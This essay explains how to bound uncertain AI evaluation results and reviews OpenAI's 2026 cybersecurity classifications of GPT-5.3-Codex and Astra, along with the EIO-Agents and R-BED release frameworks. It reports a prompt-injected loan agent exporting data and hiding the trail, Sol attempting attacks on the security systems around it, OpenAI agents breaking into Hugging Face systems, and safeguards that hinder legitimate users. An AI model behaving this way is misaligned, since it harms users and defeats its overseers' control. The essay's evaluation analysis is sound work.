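A result that places the rate between 25% and 80% supports a claim that the rate is at least 25%. It doesn't support a claim that the rate is below 40%, but it doesn't show that the rate is above 40% either, because both 30% and 80% are possible.

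Grading 20 more runs would narrow the range from 50 points to 30:

| Passes among the 20 new grades | New range | Is the rate below 40%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% to 60% | Unknown |
| 5 | 35% to 65% | Unknown |
| 10 | 40% to 70% | No |
| 20 | 50% to 80% | No |

No result from these 20 runs could prove that the rate is below 40%, because that would take at least 41 failures among the 50 missing grades. A developer hoping to show that a model is below the threshold should therefore plan to grade nearly all 50 of those runs, though it can stop once it finds ten passes, since 41 failures are then impossible.

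If the developer picks the 20 runs at random, it can also estimate the pass rate for all 100. Five passes out of 20 would put that rate between about 36% and 52%, with 95% confidence. This doesn't work if the developer grades the 20 shortest runs, or the 20 that happen to have complete logs, because those may differ from the rest.

Complete grading doesn't remove all doubt about rare events. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for authorising AI systems, uses a standard formula for tests in which the event never happens. If n independent trials produce no successful attack, then with confidence c the true success rate is at most

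1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

At 95% confidence, a developer needs 29 trials with no failures to show that the failure rate is below 10%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

### OpenAI's cybersecurity classifications in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI had to classify two models when its tests could not settle how dangerous they were. It had already said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity.

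| Date | Conclusion | Evidence that OpenAI cited | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | GPT-5.3-Codex may be High | Passing scores on three benchmarks | Release with monitoring and identity checks for some users |
| August 7 | Astra may be Critical | Preliminary tests and expert assessments | Pause in internal work that did not meet stricter controls |
| September 1 | Astra is Critical | Two exploit benchmarks and expert-led attacks | Release with restricted access to advanced hacking abilities |

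OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced ways to break in, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing this consistently. It chose one benchmark for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, which is "necessary but not sufficient" for High. On the benchmark of simulated networks, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight. A scenario counted as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, which is sensible in a test for danger because an attacker can keep trying.

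OpenAI used CVE-Bench to measure consistency but, because of infrastructure problems, ran only 34 of its 40 tasks, three times each. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, so its score on the full set could lie anywhere from about 77% to 92%. GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough for High, scored 87%. The two models were only about three passes apart, while the six missing tasks would have added 18 attempts. If the threshold lay between their scores, results on the missing tasks could have determined which side of it GPT-5.3-Codex fell on.

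There was also evidence against High. When Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, the model solved none of them. This result would have been a strong objection if OpenAI had needed proof that the model was High. But OpenAI was asking whether it could rule High out, and it could not do that based on failures on one test when three other tests pointed towards High.

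Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the model as the first that "hits 'high'", although the company's own post said it had no "definitive evidence".

OpenAI drew the opposite kind of conclusion about AI self-improvement, where it ruled out High for the same model. It cited two tests, one of which has only 20 problems. Any fault that lowered those scores would have made the model look safer, so this conclusion needed more checking than the precautionary one. (METR had the same problem in June, when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical without a reliable time horizon.)

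The August announcement about Astra came the day after OpenAI reached its conclusion. OpenAI cited results from the previous few days but gave no scores, so outsiders could not check them. The lack of detail would seriously weaken a claim that a model is safe, but it matters less here because the announcement justified extra caution while testing continued.

By September 1, OpenAI had better evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, all made public between June and August. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it built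 an attack that broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control.

Contamination may have inflated the 100% score, so it could not show that Astra had the ability. It could still support a finding of "cannot rule out", because the likely error would only have made OpenAI too cautious. Success on previously unknown flaws is much stronger evidence of ability, because no training data could have contained their solutions.

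The published examples don't fully match OpenAI's definition of Critical. One of its two conditions is finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", but the expert-led examples cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published. The gap made little difference to internal safeguards, since OpenAI had already tightened them in August because Astra might be Critical.

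OpenAI released Astra on September 3. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that users could do defensive tasks such as secure code review, but not create exploits. The release decision depended on whether these safeguards worked. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests that tempted the model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

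Finding no failures is evidence that there are none, with the limits described above. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. OpenAI concedes in a note added on September 9 to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Two proposals for linking evidence to decisions

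OpenAI's leaders made these decisions by judgement, and there is no agreed method for making them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists deployment decisions among the areas with unresolved problems. Two recent proposals set out explicit rules.

Bousetouane (2026), in *EIO-Agents*, keeps evidence, proof and decision separate. Evidence is what the test recorded, such as a tool call. A claim that the agent misbehaved counts as proven only if it meets three conditions:

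- Software or an identified person decided it, not an AI judge.
- It cites something the agent itself did.
- The evidence shows exactly the behaviour in question or, if it shows only something narrower, the result recurred in every retest.

The release decision is PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK. A proven failure can lead to BLOCK, but an unproven one can lead only to REVIEW, where a person makes the decision.

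Bousetouane applies these rules to an agent that assesses loan applications. A planted message told the agent to export data to an outside address and then delete the address from its notes. The agent said it had exported the data and would delete the address. The log contained the tool call, and the failure recurred in all five retests, so the recommendation was BLOCK. An exam-grading agent also obeyed a planted instruction and got the same overall score, 49, but its failure recurred in none of the five retests, and the recommendation was REVIEW.

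EIO-Agents also records evaluator errors separately from agent failures. HAL would have avoided its false zeros by doing the same. However, EIO-Agents then leaves those errors out of the score, which would have made HAL's Generalist scaffold look too good. For one measure of the loan agent, two of 16 scored claims were failures and another eight had evaluator errors. If all eight applied to the agent, it failed between 8% and 42% of the 24 claims, and a reader needs that range as well as the score.

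Bousetouane ran the method on three archives from a test harness made by ProofAgent.ai, where he works, and on one small handwritten example from a fictional evaluator. The software reliably reproduces its own records and detects changes to them. Nobody has yet built an independent version or shown that the rules lead to better release decisions.

Srivastava's method, R-BED, deals with how long evidence stays valid. Each piece of evidence names the exact configuration that produced it, the parts of the system it depends on, a review date and, where needed, an expiry date. When a part changes, the effect depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relied on that part:

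| Reliance on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes "Unresolved", and the person who authorised the system has to review that decision. An unresolved claim doesn't show that the system is safe, and R-BED forbids full deployment while a claim connected to severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

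Srivastava describes an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The claim is that a separate check stops refunds over the limit and fails at most 10% of the time. In 25 forced attempts, no excessive refund gets through, but the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved. After an improvement, 60 attempts without a failure lower the bound to 6% and support the claim. A major change to the model then invalidates this evidence but doesn't affect a test of how quickly staff detect problems.

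R-BED has even less practical support than EIO-Agents. Every number in its example is made up, the part that tracks expiry exists only as a demonstration script, and Srivastava says nobody has validated the method. R-BED also has no rule for many small patches that add up to a large change. Its list of parts covers the deployed system, such as the model, prompts and tools, so a user worried about faulty tests would have to add the grader and the benchmark version to the list.

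Separating evaluator errors and setting expiry dates are still practices worth copying. Both take little effort and address faults that have already occurred, but neither framework is trustworthy enough to automate the release decision.

### How to reopen a decision

Suppose a firm tested two agents on the same 100 tasks in March. Agent A passed 55 and Agent B passed 30, so the firm bought the more expensive agent, A. In September it learns that 50 of B's runs never reached the grader. It can reopen the decision in four steps.

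1. **Find the dependent claims.** The firm looks for every claim that used the faulty harness. "A is better than B" depends on B's missing grades. "A completes at least half our tasks" doesn't, because the grader scored all of A's runs. The firm also looks for copies of the 30% in presentations and other teams' records.
2. **Recompute or bound them.** Until the firm knows more, B's score is somewhere between 30% and 80%. The firm still has the trajectories, so it grades the missing 50 and finds 13 passes. B's corrected score is 43%. Had the firm deleted the trajectories, it would have to run the tasks again or work with the range.
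3. **Decide again.** A's lead has fallen from 25 points to 12. In March the firm had agreed that A's higher price was worth paying only for a lead of at least 15 points. By that standard it should switch to B when the contract ends, unless the cost of switching is too high. Using the standard from March keeps the firm from lowering the bar to defend its original choice.
4. **Record the change.** The record gives the old and new scores, the fault, the date, the decisions that depended on the score, and what the firm did about each. It should include decisions that stayed the same, so that nobody has to investigate them again.

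OpenAI did something similar on a small scale after it found the exposed logging service in its simulated networks. It fixed the exposure and retested GPT-5.3-Codex on the two affected scenarios. The model solved one by the intended route and failed the other. Without the fix, OpenAI would have counted 13 solved scenarios instead of 12.

The Astra system card's change log covers part of the last step. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. Anyone who copied the old figures can learn from the dated entry that they were revised, but the entry doesn't list those figures or identify any decisions that used them. When OpenAI withdrew the two SWE-bench benchmarks, it also left unclear which decisions, if any, had used their results.

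The direction of the error determines what to do between discovering the fault and finishing the new analysis. R-BED lets a system keep operating until a set deadline on evidence that needs a retest, but forbids giving it more authority in the meantime. That is reasonable for the firm in the example, but if a fault may have hidden a dangerous ability, the developer should restrict the model before redoing the analysis.

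### The cost of caution and the cost of a false result

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes acting only when confidence in a decision exceeds a threshold based on the stakes and the relative harm of each possible error. If the evidence falls short, an organisation can wait, add other protections or accept that it cannot yet justify acting. The paper provides no ready-made way to measure that confidence, but simple arithmetic shows why the threshold can differ widely between decisions.

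Let p be the chance that a model has a dangerous ability, L the loss if the developer releases it without safeguards, e the share of that loss that safeguards would prevent, and C their cost. Safeguards are worth their cost when

p > C/(eL).

If safeguards cost $2 million and would prevent 80% of a $100 million loss, they are worth adding whenever the probability of that loss is above 2.5%. A developer could be 95% sure that its model is harmless and still be right to add them. Nobody can accurately estimate the loss from a major cyberattack, but this calculation shows why being unable to rule out harm can be a good enough reason to act.

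Caution can, however, delay development and use more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run, which did not restart until August 28. It estimates that monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI took these measures partly because of Astra's classification and partly in response to a July incident in which its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

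Safeguards can also hinder legitimate users. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor on deliberately difficult examples, only 24% of the responses it flagged were truly high-risk, though the rate may differ for ordinary traffic. False alarms take up reviewers' time and can delay the discovery of real attackers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page says that high-risk traffic goes to the less capable GPT-5.2, so a security researcher whose legitimate work is flagged may get weaker help. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

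A developer can almost never rule out a dangerous ability completely, so a restriction justified by doubt alone may never end. OpenAI says it will adjust Astra's safeguards and expand access, but *Path to Astra* doesn't say what evidence would be enough for those changes. A precautionary restriction should come with a review date and a description of the result that would lift it.

OpenAI's caution over Astra still looks justified. The delays lasted weeks, and the company can loosen restrictions later, while the damage from a serious attack could be permanent. The case for caution over GPT-5.3-Codex was weaker because the evidence was more mixed, but its safeguards were also less disruptive, since most users kept their access.

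For an ordinary purchase, the same reasoning may favour going ahead. If regrading a test costs $5,000 and has a 10% chance of preventing a $200,000 mistake, the expected saving is $20,000, so regrading is worthwhile. If the mistake would cost only $20,000, the expected saving is $2,000, and the buyer would do better to skip the regrading and start with a short contract.

How strong the evidence must be also depends on whether the developer can correct a mistake after release. OpenAI can restrict or withdraw a model that it serves through its own interface. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies that others have downloaded, so it needs stronger evidence before release.
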